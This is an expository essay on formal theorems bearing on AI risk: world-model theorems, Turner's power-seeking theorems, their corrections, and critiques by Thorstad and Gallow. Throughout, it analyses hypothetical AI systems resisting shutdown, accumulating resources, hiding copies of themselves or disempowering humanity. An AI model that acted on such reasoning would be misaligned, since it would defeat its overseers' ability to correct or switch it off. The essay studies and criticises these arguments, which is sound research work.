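A similar case comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and living things. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, Conant and Ashby (1970) stated that controlling a system requires making a model of it. They concluded that to succeed as a regulator for survival, a brain must learn by forming models of its environment. *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) reports more than 1,700 citations of the paper and continuing debate over whether it proves the claim in its title.

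In the set-up, an outcome depends on the state of a system and the regulator's response. A regulator is "good" if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. Conant and Ashby measure predictability by the outcome's *entropy*, which is 0 bits when one outcome is certain, 1 bit when two are equally likely, and about 0.47 bits when they split 90 to 10. Suppose the weather is either cold or hot, and a controller can heat or cool a room. If the controller heats the room on cold days and cools it on hot ones, the room is always mild and the entropy is zero.

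Conant and Ashby first prove that all of an optimal regulator's responses to a given state lead to the same outcome. If two responses led to different outcomes, shifting probability towards the more common outcome would lower the entropy, so the regulator would not be optimal. The regulator can therefore drop all but one response to each state without loss. It then follows a rule that assigns one response to each state, and Conant and Ashby call such a regulator a model of the system.

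The rule need not contain any information about the system. If the cooling is strong enough to freeze the room in any weather, a controller that always cools also brings the entropy to zero. It therefore qualifies as a "good" regulator and a "model" of the weather, even though it leaves the room freezing and ignores the weather. The word "every" is also too strong, because Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, and dismiss those as unnecessarily complex. They saw how such a claim could go wrong, remarking that one might assert almost anything and then "ensure its truth simply by adjusting the definitions".

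*Thoughts on the Good Regulator Theorem* (2022) judges Conant and Ashby's main theorem "correct but trivial". Researchers in artificial life, who build simple simulated creatures and robots, have produced many agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) agrees that Conant and Ashby did not prove the claim in their title, and credits blog posts by John Baez (2016) and John Wentworth (2021) with noticing this earlier.

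### Two repairs

Wentworth's post, *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, identifies another problem. The proof assumes that the regulator sees the system's state directly, in which case it has nothing to reconstruct. Wentworth first gives it indirect evidence instead, and replaces low entropy with high expected utility. The simplest optimal regulator then acts as if it had worked out the probability of each possible state from the evidence and forgotten everything else. But acting as if one had done a calculation is compatible with never doing it. (Wentworth was unsure whether the result would hold for entropy. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later extended the original theorem to noise and imperfect knowledge.)

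To show that the regulator must store a model, Wentworth makes the evidence arrive in two batches and requires the regulator to keep as little information as possible from the first. It is like a night nurse who watches a patient and leaves a note for a doctor, who in the morning has only the note and a question to answer. If the question is always whether the patient may get up, a one-word note is enough. But suppose that whenever two nights of evidence point to different probabilities for the patient's condition, some possible question has a different best answer for each night. Since the nurse can't know which question is coming, the note has to record the full set of probabilities, and it records nothing else because it must be as short as possible.

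This is a real model, but the proof requires optimal decisions, the smallest sufficient memory and a rich enough range of later questions. One reader, who admitted they lacked the mathematics to check the post, took it to show that, under plausible conditions, neural networks trained on complex open-ended tasks will build, remember and use internal models. That goes well beyond the theorem, because trained networks are not optimal and nothing forces them to store the least possible information.

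Virgo and colleagues change the meaning of "model" instead. They call an agent a good regulator if, from at least some starting points, the agent and its environment stay within acceptable limits indefinitely. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them correctly on new inputs. A thermostat in its "on" state, for example, might count as believing that the room is within a certain range of temperatures. This theorem covers every good regulator, but the beliefs depend partly on the observer's interpretation and can be trivial. The model-free creatures of artificial life are therefore no longer counterexamples, because an observer can interpret them as having nearly empty models.

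### General agents and world models

A much stronger result came from Google DeepMind. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as an estimate of the probability that each action leads from one state to another. Their theorem has conditions on both the environment and the agent:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions. Its probabilities never change, every state is reachable from every other, and the agent always sees the current state.
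- The agent takes goals as instructions and never acts at random. For every goal with up to *n* subgoals in sequence, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent.

Under these conditions, someone who can query the agent's policy can estimate any transition probability P with an error of at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 7 percentage points when *n* is 101, and within 0.7 percentage points when *n* is 10,001.

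The method is to give the agent a choice between two goals and see which it picks. Suppose a door opens on 30% of attempts. A robot can either press a red button and then get through the door at most *r* times in ten attempts, or press a blue button and then get through more than *r* times. When *r* is 2, the first goal has a 38% chance of success, so the robot should press blue. When *r* is 3, the chance is 65%, so it should press red. From the switch at 3, an observer can infer that the door opens between about 26% and 36% of the time, and more attempts would narrow the range.

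A constant rule could not pass this test, so the theorem is not empty like the 1970 result. It also avoids the problem with utility functions. Richens and colleagues note that one can attribute beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random, so doing so doesn't show that the agent has learned anything. Their method instead recovers the environment's true probabilities. They also prove that an agent that pursues only goals for the next step doesn't need to know these probabilities, only which action is most likely to work.

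Some of the assumptions can be relaxed. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, which made the theorem's guarantee uninformative. A simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act at random and to environments they see only in part. For random agents, the estimate is less accurate and δ must be below one half.

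In this proof, a "general" agent is one that can achieve many goals in a single environment, not one that can cope with new environments. "Contain" means that an outsider can calculate the probabilities from the agent's responses. Richens and colleagues say they have not shown that the agent uses a model to plan. A reader could easily assume that it does, especially since people now also use "world model" for video generators and learned simulators, according to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026).

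Richens and colleagues also argue that their theorem guarantees people can extract an accurate world model from any sufficiently capable agent, which would help with safety. The guarantee holds only in environments that meet the theorem's assumptions. Extracting world models from agents in the open world is a research programme, and they list scalable extraction methods as future work.

### Suggestive names

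Alex Turner, who had proved some of the best-known theorems about power-seeking, came to think that such language had misled the whole field. His *Dreams of AI alignment* (2024) takes up an old complaint by the computer scientist Drew McDermott that a programmer who names a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is assuming what the program was supposed to demonstrate. McDermott suggested naming the loop "G0034" and seeing whether anyone still believed that the program understood. Turner makes the same complaint about "reward", "agent", "optimal", "power-seeking" and many other terms. He estimates that he lost about 3,000 hours to such "word games" and asserts that much of the case for accidental harm from AI depends on them.

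In the best reply to *Dreams of AI alignment*, a commenter agreed that the terms are suggestive but said this shows little about the case for risk. The commenter's example was Ajeya Cotra's argument that ordinary training methods could produce an AI system that takes over. The commenter said the argument would still hold if "reward" were replaced throughout with "thing that resulted in reinforcement". Turner disagreed, because without the word "reward" it is harder to justify singling out one guess about what a trained system will pursue. They now disagree about how training shapes goals, which is more useful than disagreeing about vocabulary. Another commenter suggested criticizing arguments rather than language. People who use "expectation" for a weighted average rarely think it implies that anything is conscious, and if someone does reason badly with a term, spelling out its meaning can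 show them the mistake.

Both sides can therefore test an argument by replacing the loaded word with its definition and checking whether the conclusion still follows.

| Argument | With the definition put in | Does the conclusion follow? |
|---|---|---|
| The system is a utility maximizer, so it will resist shutdown | Some function ranks what the system does above everything else it could do, so it will resist shutdown | No; the function may favour going limp |
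| A good regulator is a model, so brains must build models | The simplest regulator with the most predictable outcomes gives one response to each state, so brains must build models | No; the response may be the same for every state |
| General agents contain world models, so they plan with them | An outsider can calculate an environment's probabilities from the agent's responses, so the agent plans with them | No, though it does follow that the information is recoverable |
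| Training maximizes reward, so the system will want reward | Training makes high-scoring behaviour more common, so the system will want high scores | Only with a further premise about what training instils |

The test works well for theorems, which come with exact definitions, but less well for terms such as "optimization pressure", where a proposed definition often fails to match what the speaker meant. For such terms, another commenter recommends asking for a typical example and following the argument through it. Someone who claims that "unbounded optimization wants to take over the world" might give the example of an AI system that wants to make as many left shoes as possible, and would therefore turn every available resource into shoes. A sceptic can then dispute a particular step, such as whether other things would be equal, or whether anything like a current AI system would want shoes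 in that way.

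## The power-seeking theorems and their corrections

Turner came to regret the term "power-seeking", among others, although his theorems define it exactly. He and his colleagues also set out to count how many goals favour gaining power, which Benson-Tilsen and Soares had not done. Turner, Smith and colleagues made a first attempt in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019) and revised it for two years. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, published the paper in 2021, and Turner considered that version very different from the original.

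### What POWER measures

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and write POWER in capitals for the formal quantity. For an agent in state *s*,

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average, over reward functions R, of [V(*s*) − R(*s*)].

- R is a reward function that the agent might have, and the average runs over some probability distribution of such functions.
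- γ is the *discount rate*, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the agent cares about the future. If γ is 1/2, a reward one step away counts for half as much as a reward now, and a reward two steps away for a quarter.
- V(*s*) is the total discounted reward that the agent collects, starting from *s*, if it follows the best possible policy for R.
- R(*s*) comes off because the agent is already in *s* and can't affect that reward any more.
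- (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average per step. Without it, the total would usually grow without limit as γ approached 1.

Suppose a robot stands at a fork where one path leads to an off switch and the other to a corridor with three rooms. Once the robot is off or has entered a room, it stays there for good. Each state has a random reward between 0 and 1. A robot that is off has no choices left, so it gets 1/2 per step on average. A robot in the corridor can pick the best of the three rooms, and the highest of three such random numbers averages 3/4. The robot's POWER is therefore 1/2 when it is off and 3/4 in the corridor. With *n* rooms, its POWER in the corridor would be *n*/(*n* + 1).

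In this theory, an action counts as power-seeking only in comparison with another action, and only for that one step. The robot seeks power when it takes the corridor instead of switching off, and gives some up when it settles in a room. Turner's blog post about the paper, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, gives the example of a clown who steals millions from organized crime and then burns the money. The clown sought POWER by stealing the money and gave it up by burning it, so there is no single answer to whether he was seeking power overall.

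### Most reward functions

POWER depends on which reward functions go into the average. If all of them reward being off and nothing else, the robot has the most POWER when it is off. Early versions of the theory avoided this by assuming that each state's reward was drawn independently from the same distribution, as in the robot example. Turner did not expect realistic tasks to have rewards like that. The 2021 version drops the assumption and counts permutations instead.

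Suppose the four places where the robot can end up (off, or one of the three rooms) have the rewards 10, 6, 3 and 1 in some order. There are 24 ways to assign those numbers. In six of them, the 10 goes to being off. A robot that cares only about the long run should switch itself off in those six cases and take the corridor in the other 18, so shutdown is optimal under a quarter of the permutations. (The paper also shuffles the rewards of the fork and the corridor, but the robot only passes through those, and the share is still a quarter.)

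In the theorems, a statement holds for "most" reward functions if, for any choice of starting rewards, at least as many permutations of those rewards agree with the statement as disagree. This is weaker than the everyday meaning of "most" because it allows a tie. Each theorem has an additional condition which ensures that, for at least one choice of starting rewards, more permutations agree than disagree. The definition also counts every permutation equally, although Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some permutations than others.

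The proofs rely on swapping rewards between outcomes. In any assignment of rewards that makes shutdown the best outcome, exchanging the reward for being off with the reward for the first room makes the first room the best outcome, so the robot should take the corridor. The swap never turns two different assignments into the same one, because repeating it restores the original. So at least as many assignments favour the corridor as favour shutdown.

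### The two main theorems

Both theorems are about an agent that follows an optimal policy in an MDP with finitely many states and always sees which state it is in.

The first holds at every discount rate. Suppose the agent can take action *a* or action *b*, and that the courses open to it after *a* include a copy of the courses open after *b*. "Copy" has a strict meaning here. There must be a way of swapping states in pairs that turns every course after *b* into a course after *a*, step for step. Two conclusions then hold for most reward functions:

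- Action *a* leads to at least as much POWER as *b*, provided that the agent can't return to its starting state after taking *b*.
- Action *a* is at least as likely as *b* to be optimal, provided that, from its starting state, the agent can reach the states that follow *a* or *b* only by taking one of those two actions, or an equivalent one.

The robot at the fork fails this test, because it reaches the off state in one step but needs two to reach a room. The mismatch matters when γ is close to 0, because the robot is then so impatient that it compares only the reward for being off with the reward for being in the corridor, and each is higher in half of the permutations. The theorem would apply if switching off took an extra step, in which the robot powers down. Swapping "powering down" with the corridor, and "off" with the first room, would then turn the shutdown course into the course that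 leads to the first room. Turner and colleagues call such symmetries "hard-to-satisfy".

The second theorem needs a looser match but covers only agents that maximize their average reward over the long run. For these agents, all that matters is the share of time they end up spending in each state, such as all of it in one room or half in each of two. Call each division of time a long-run pattern. Suppose one set of patterns within the agent's reach contains a copy of a second set, and no other pattern worth choosing shares a state with either set. Then, for most reward functions, the first set is at least as likely as the second to contain an optimal pattern.

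Turner and colleagues derive their result about shutdown from this theorem. If an agent can stay forever in any of several states, then for most reward functions, ending up outside any given one of them is at least as good as ending up in it. Shutdown is one of these states, but unlike most of the others, the agent can't leave it, so it can end up elsewhere only by avoiding shutdown altogether. In Pac-Man, touching a ghost leads to a single "game over" state, while a living player can still reach thousands of others. Most ways of assigning rewards to the game's states therefore make it optimal to avoid dying immediately, even though few of them resemble the real scoring.

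Turner and colleagues go further in the discussion section. They write that agents of this kind "would generally stop us from deactivating them, if physically possible", and conjecture that farsighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. But they caution that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their results don't prove that a superintelligent AI system would seek power.

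### College or trade school

In a December 2019 post, *Seeking Power is Provably Instrumentally Convergent in MDPs*, Turner initially claimed without qualification that optimal policies tend to seek power. Shah and another alignment researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, told Turner that the theorem did not support this claim. Turner published a correction the same month, *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, with an example that Shah had suggested.

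Suppose someone leaving school can go to college, which leads to two careers, or to trade school, which leads to a third. People who finish trade school can still go to college afterwards. Only the careers carry rewards, and each of the three is equally likely to be the best.

| First step | Careers still open | POWER (random rewards, distant future) | Chance of being optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| College | 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
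| Trade school | 3 | 3/4 | 1/3 |

Trade school gives more POWER because it leaves every career open. But two times out of three, the best career requires college, which makes trade school a detour. Turner wrote that the example "kills any hope" of a theorem that agents seek the future states with the most power. An appendix to the published paper contains a proof of this, using an environment with the same four numbers.

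A second problem was that the theorem meant to connect POWER to optimal behaviour, though true, gave no independent way to find out what agents would do. It divided the POWER of a state into contributions from the courses of action open to the agent. For random rewards between 0 and 1, it showed that if one set of courses contributes 2*K* times as much POWER as another, it is at least *K* times as likely to contain the best course. But a course's contribution is the probability that it is best, multiplied by the average reward it brings when it is best. In the school example, each career has a 1/3 chance of being best and brings an average reward of 3/4 when it is, so it contributes 1/4, and calculating that 1/4 requires already knowing the 1/3. Turner called the relationship "a bit tautological".

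Turner softened the language of the post and added "Often" to its title. He also wrote that he knew of no incorrect proof in the paper and that the fault Shah and Kosoy had found was one of interpretation. The claims about Pac-Man still held, but only for agents that care enough about the distant future. The closest thing to a faulty proof was in a follow-up post, which sketched proofs for rewards that are not drawn independently. Turner withdrew the sketches after deciding that the real theorems would look different.

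A year later, in *2019 Review Rewrite*, Turner considered whether another theorem could still prove the general claim and concluded that it "just isn't true in general". His new counterexample doesn't depend on how power is defined. In it, an agent can go to a dead end or to a state that still offers a choice. If most rewards are high and a few are low, the dead end can be the better choice for most reward functions drawn this way. Turner rewrote the post around conditions that are sufficient for power-seeking. The 2021 paper, which by then included Shah as an author, takes the same approach.

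Wentworth reviewed the post for LessWrong and made a different criticism. He thought the definition of power was basically correct but the MDP was a bad setting for it, because an MDP treats the whole world as one undivided state. This makes it hard to say what a resource is, which parts of the world an agent controls, or whether two agents are competing for the same thing. Turner replied, "You're right." The criticism affects a claim that is very important to the case for AI risk, that farsighted optimal agents will usually acquire resources. The paper's second version stated this as the result of a theorem, but the published version states it only as a conjecture.

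### What counts as a state

The most persistent critic was a commenter called Ofer, who estimated that he had spent more than 40 hours on the paper. His main objection was that the results depend on how one describes the states. Any environment can be "unrolled" by adding to each state a log of the agent's actions so far. The log affects nothing else, but if the agent always has the same number of actions to choose from and the rewards are random and independent, every state in the unrolled environment has the same POWER.

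For example, suppose a robot has two buttons, one of which switches it off, and a log records every press, including presses after the robot is off, which do nothing. After ten presses there are 1,024 possible logs, and in half of them the first press was the off button. If the rewards attach to these final logs, switching off immediately is optimal under half of the permutations of those rewards, however many rooms the robot could have visited by staying on.

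Turner accepted the calculation but replied that a reward function over logs can reward any sequence of actions, like the utility functions Shah had constructed for twitching robots, so it is unsurprising that no sequence is favoured. The goals people want to give AI systems are about the world and have much more structure. In *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, he added that the agent's design and the workings of its environment determine how the states should be described, so theorists cannot choose the description freely.

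Ofer asked what was special about the log, since the video from a security camera in the room could do the same job. Turner answered that once the camera is destroyed, the agent can no longer affect what it records, whereas the log would somehow have to keep recording the agent's choices. He later called the camera example interesting but said he didn't want to spend more time on the discussion. Ofer's last point was that if one can work out a world's past from its present state, that state already contains a log.

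Turner's point about the structure of real goals is a good reason to expect that those goals will usually favour staying on. But the theorem was attractive partly because it seemed to require no assumption about which goals are likely, and relying on Turner's point gives up that advantage. If the result depends on whether rewards attach to places or to logs, the argument needs a premise about what AI systems will care about.

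Ofer also looked for ordinary environments where the theorems fail or mislead. One was a one-way street with five places, the last of which is shutdown. At each place a car can stay or drive on. Driving on always gives up options, so it lowers the car's POWER. Yet the first place is the best of the five under only a fifth of the permutations, so the car should usually drive on. Turner answered that the car should still usually stop before the end, since shutdown is also the best of the five under only a fifth of the permutations. Both are right, because the second theorem is about where agents end up and, as the published paper warns, doesn't cover what they do on the way.

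Another case was Pac-Man with a ghost that moves at random. No policy can then guarantee that a living player reaches any particular end state, so none of the player's options is an exact copy of certain death, and the theorem doesn't apply. The paper now says that irregular randomness can make its condition hard to satisfy. Turner thinks the symmetry needn't be exact, because adding a little randomness to a world would not stop agents from tending to stay alive. This is very plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove it.

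Some of these comments changed the paper's wording. A draft from June 2021 suggested that optimal policies tend to avoid breaking a vase in their path, because a broken vase leaves fewer options. Ofer objected that a reward function can favour broken vases as easily as whole ones. Turner explained that he had meant only that agents tend not to break the vase straight away, and the published sentence includes the word "immediately".

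Ofer thought the paper was also hard to assess because readers needed about 20 definitions to understand the theorems and got no simple account of which environments they covered. He advised people not to cite it as a formal proof of a core argument about AI risk. Turner agreed with the advice but thought the paper's own caveats had made it unnecessary. He also conceded that the paper should explain its conditions better.

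NeurIPS reviewers had seen an earlier version. Turner says two of their reviews were extremely positive, and one was very negative and pointed out real shortcomings, which he then fixed.

### Agents that can be retargeted

The 2021 theorems are about optimal policies, but the swapping argument doesn't require optimality. Suppose the robot at the fork heads for the worst of its four end states. Being off is the worst state under a quarter of the permutations, so the robot still takes the corridor under the other three quarters. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, NeurIPS 2022) isolated the property that makes the argument work.

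"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" considers any procedure that takes a parameter, such as a utility function, and gives the probability that the agent brings about each outcome. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if a single permutation turns every parameter that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. Then, for any parameter, at least as many of its permutations favour B as favour A.

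A stronger version gives a ratio. If *n* permutations each have this effect, and they never produce the same parameter twice, then at least *n* times as many permutations favour B as favour A. In the robot example, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for each of the three rooms gives three such permutations, so the ratio is at least 3 to 1, which matches the earlier count of 18 to 6. The stronger version also answers a question from the 2021 paper about whether more symmetries guarantee a stronger tendency.

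Many procedures are retargetable, including some that are far from optimal. An agent can pick at random from the outcomes it considers good enough, or from all outcomes. This differs from picking *actions* at random, which Turner and Tadepalli compare to turning a steering wheel at random, as opposed to driving to a random destination. A procedure that always chooses A, whatever its parameter, is not retargetable.

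To apply this to trained agents, Turner and Tadepalli use *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps and collects treasure. The learning algorithm DQN explores too poorly to get out of the first room, so no change to the rewards for items will make it train an agent that leaves. DQN is therefore not retargetable in this respect. An algorithm that can explore three more rooms might train an agent that stays in the first room because the key there is worth more than a sword elsewhere. If the two values were swapped, it would train an agent that goes to get the sword. Turner and Tadepalli infer that better learning algorithms will tend to be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will therefore train agents that tend to seek power in the real world.

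This formalization is more realistic because it doesn't assume that trained agents are optimal. But it does assume that their decisions are retargetable, which has to be checked. Turner and Tadepalli prove this for simple procedures. For advanced AI systems, they rely on what they call speculation that different training rewards would produce correspondingly different goals. They list three situations in which the results either don't apply or give no cause for concern: the system's goals match human interests, its decisions are not retargetable, or they are retargetable only over immediate actions and not over final outcomes. They still count permutations equally, so "most" has the same limits as before.

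### Turner's verdict

In May 2023 Turner added a warning to the top of the original blog post. He called the post "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", because he no longer believed that trained agents pursue reward in the way it assumes. When he announced the 2022 paper, he had already written that the 2021 paper relies heavily on this mistaken assumption and the 2022 paper less so. He is still proud of the 2021 paper, but thinks only the 2022 paper has a chance of applying to realistic agents.

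While Turner was still working on optimal policies, Ngo had raised the more basic objection that it is misguided to think about them at all. The optimal policy for a human, judged by reproductive success, would be the best possible arrangement of neurons. Someone with that brain would probably be born knowing vast amounts, but this doesn't help predict what people do. Ngo compared an optimal policy to a cheat sheet, which gives the same answers as skill in very simple cases but is otherwise different from it. He also noted that instrumental convergence concerns the goals a system has learned, which may look nothing like the reward functions used to train it.

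Turner defended the work as a first approximation. He said it was better to start with a simple model, like a physicist's spherical cow, and then ask which differences from real cows matter. Ngo objected that this simplification changed what the model predicted. He compared it to giving the cow infinite weight, so that the model seemed to predict that the cow would roll downhill but really predicted that it would swallow the hill.

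Turner later added a note to the exchange saying that Ngo had been "very right", and that not listening had been "a serious error" that made his work much less useful. He still thinks the theorems are informative about agents that plan using an internal utility function, which differs from the reward function used in training. Ngo objected that the formalization was unrealistic, and even a perfect check of the proofs would not have found that problem.

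Researchers still cite the theorems, often alongside Turner's own doubts about them. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the 2021 result among its evidence that power-seeking is "proven or measured" wherever proof or measurement is currently possible, but also notes that Turner has warned against drawing conclusions about trained policies from optimal ones. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) notes that the theorems make substantial assumptions, but finds something "importantly right" in the idea behind them and tries to formalize it differently. Thorstad is less sympathetic and argues that the theorems support a different premise from the one the case for catastrophe needs.

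## What the power-seeking theorems leave unproved

Several steps separate a theorem about optimal policies from the claim that AI systems will take power from people. Bostrom's 2012 statement of instrumental convergence includes one of them, the step from a goal being useful to agents being likely to pursue it. He writes that achieving certain intermediate goals would help agents with many different final goals, in many kinds of situation, and that many intelligent agents will therefore probably pursue them.

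Thorstad does not accept that the second half follows from the first, and separates three claims:

- *Goal Realization*: power would help agents achieve many different goals.
- *Goal Pursuit*: many intelligent agents would probably pursue power.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would probably pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

An agent can find power useful and still not seek it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with no risk of capture, because Thorstad also cares about other people's welfare and the rule of law. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, adds that pursuing something means giving up other things. A billion dollars would be useful to almost anyone, but most people would rather not spend their lives trying to get it. Gallow therefore distrusts the common phrase that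 an AI system "will be incentivised" to seek power. It can mean that having power would be useful, which is easy to show, or that trying to get it would be worthwhile, which is much harder to show.

The argument for catastrophe needs some version of the third claim, but perhaps a weaker one. If only one advanced system in twenty went that far, and one was enough to cause a catastrophe, the danger would still be serious. The philosopher Christian Tarsney writes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that a 50-50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be "more than enough to worry about".

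### A result about shutdown

Thorstad's first objection is that the theorems support the wrong premise. Turner and colleagues proved results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. In the argument for catastrophe, shutdown avoidance is a reason we might be unable to switch off a system that was trying to take over, but it doesn't show that any system would try. To connect their results to that claim, Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents will accumulate resources at others' expense.

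Thorstad considers two ways to support the conjecture. The first relies on the word "power", but in the theorems an agent has POWER when it is well placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are, including benefiting humanity, drinking green tea or saving the whales. The second is that an agent will take resources and remove people so that they can't close off its options. In response, Thorstad cites Gallow's point that removing people might also close off options, since it leaves fewer agents to interact with.

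A defender can answer that resisting shutdown is bad enough by itself. A system that does so has already overruled the people in charge of it, and if its goals turn out to be flawed, those people have lost the simplest way to correct it. The premise that AI systems would resist shutdown also has support that doesn't depend on counting states. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems which suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent their shutdown button from being pressed, or cause it to be pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so.

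An AI system could avoid being switched off in many ways, and some of them, such as hiding a copy of itself, are much smaller acts than disempowering humanity. Thorstad is right that nobody has proved the claim about disempowerment, although the lack of a proof doesn't make it false.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove a theorem directly about resources that covers even agents that care about the region where people live. If nothing that happens there can lower the agent's utility by more than *c*, the agent will still take resources from the region whenever it can gain more than *c* by using them elsewhere. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, replies that the outcome depends on how much weight the agent gives to each region, and that its designers could make the human region's weight very large. By the same mathematics, the agent would then move resources *into* the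 human region. A defender might doubt that designers can control this weight, but the theorem can't help settle that question because its model includes no designers or training.

### Dreamland

The second objection applies the theorems' own method of counting to a harmless outcome. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. While there, it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere. The theorem then implies that, for most reward functions, entering Dreamland is at least as likely to be optimal as staying out.

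For example, the robot at the fork had four places to end up, one off state and three rooms, and the corridor to the rooms was best under three quarters of the permutations. If the off state is replaced with nine dream states in Dreamland, there are twelve places to end up, and the best of them is in Dreamland under three quarters of the permutations, even though the rooms haven't changed.

Thorstad argues that this leaves defenders with a dilemma. If they accept the result, the threat has an easy remedy, which is to teach AI systems about Dreamland. They could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would notice that the dream states are much alike and value them about equally, but then they have given up counting states and can no longer argue that shutdown is unlikely because it is only one state among many.

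Thorstad's robot has to choose once and for all between Dreamland and the rooms, whereas a real system that stayed out of Dreamland could probably go in later. If the corridor also leads to Dreamland, a farsighted robot never does worse by taking the corridor, and does better whenever the best place is a room. This change supports the idea that keeping options open is useful, but not the prediction that most agents will stay active in the world, because the robot still ends up in Dreamland in three quarters of the permutations.

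A better answer is to accept the other half of the dilemma and specify what AI systems will care about. Suppose the robot cares only about things outside Dreamland, such as parcels. All nine dream states are then worth the same to it, so Dreamland counts as one outcome, and the corridor is again best for most goals of this kind. Advanced systems will plausibly have goals about the outside world, since developers train them to get things done there. But this is a premise about motivation, and Turner needed the same one to answer Ofer's example of the log.

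### Values that an agent might have had

Thorstad's remaining objection is about the permutations themselves. An agent acts on the values it has, so it is unclear why it should matter what the agent would do if those values were rearranged. The 2024 paper offers one reading on which it does matter: the agent could easily have ended up with the rearranged values if its designers or training had been slightly different. Whether that is true depends on how training works, which the theorems leave out.

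Suppose Thorstad could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and values these outcomes at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to rearrange those values, 18 make one of the crimes the best option, the same proportion as those that sent the robot down the corridor. This doesn't show that Thorstad was likely to become a criminal. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the proportion without making any crime more likely.

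The obvious reply is that AI training goes wrong in ways that a human upbringing usually doesn't. Thorstad discusses an agent that learned to open chests with keys, then collected keys and ignored the chests in places with plenty of keys. But that system was very simple, and Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer as systems become more capable and train on a wider range of situations. As evidence, Thorstad asked GPT-4o, already far from the best language model available, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the search for a cancer cure. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

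Right answers in conversation are better evidence of moral understanding than of motivation, a distinction Thorstad draws in the 2024 paper. A system can give those answers and still act differently in the middle of a long task. The objection works against the permutation count, which would be the same for a well-trained agent and a badly trained one, but Thorstad's confidence in training needs separate evidence.

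### What random desires favour

Gallow grants Bostrom much more than Thorstad does. In Gallow's model, a superintelligent agent called Sia has desires, maximizes expected utility, and might want anything at all. Each complete way the world could turn out, or *world*, has a number that measures how well it would satisfy Sia. Gallow puts three constraints on our uncertainty about these numbers:

- We do not expect any world to satisfy Sia better than any other.
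- Each world is as likely to beat the average by a given amount as to fall short of it by that amount.
- Learning how well one world satisfies Sia reveals nothing about the others.

So, for any two options in a single decision, Sia is as likely to prefer one as the other. But Gallow finds three biases that appear when there are more options or when one choice leads to another.

Sia tends to choose options that leave less to chance. Suppose one option leads to a certain outcome, and two others are each a coin toss between two further outcomes. If Sia's desires follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), it picks the certain outcome about 37% of the time and each coin toss about 32%. The value of a coin toss is the average of two random values, so it is less often very good or very bad, and the coin toss is less often the best option.

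Sia also tends to keep its desires. Suppose it will soon choose between *a* and *b*, and can first change its desires to ones that favour *a*. If it keeps its present desires, it will get whichever of the two it now prefers, but if it changes them it will certainly get *a*. Keeping them offers two chances of a good outcome instead of one, and is better two times in three if all the values come from the same distribution. (This bias has its own critics. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.)

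The last bias favors choices that allow more choices later. Suppose Sia sees a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait for the next. With ten prizes, the first has only a one in ten chance of being the best, so Sia waits nine times out of ten.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence. A preference for more choices can even endanger the agent. If Sia, a hypothetical agent with random desires, can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it survives, it will usually play. This example depends on the safe option ending all further choices, which staying alive rarely does. Gallow thinks the results of killing everyone might be hard to predict and might leave Sia with fewer decisions to make. The biases Gallow does find "at best weakly support"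 Bostrom's conclusion that catastrophe is the default outcome.

A commenter on a draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* objected that its models were too simple to let Sia put itself in a better position for later. In a richer world, the commenter argued, most agents with random goals would gain technology and resources early and use them afterwards. Gallow replied that plans that gain power are more numerous but leave more to chance, and that it was hard to know which of these opposing biases would be stronger. Gallow had proved that Sia is as likely to prefer one plan as another, but the commenter answered that this result means something different when the options are long plans. Suppose one plan makes a million small changes to the world, and another first improves the agent's technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. Sia is equally likely to prefer either, but the commenter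 thought it more important how many of the *best* plans begin by improving technology, which could be nearly all of them. The commenter also suggested a model with no chance in it and the same number of actions on either path, so that neither bias would apply.

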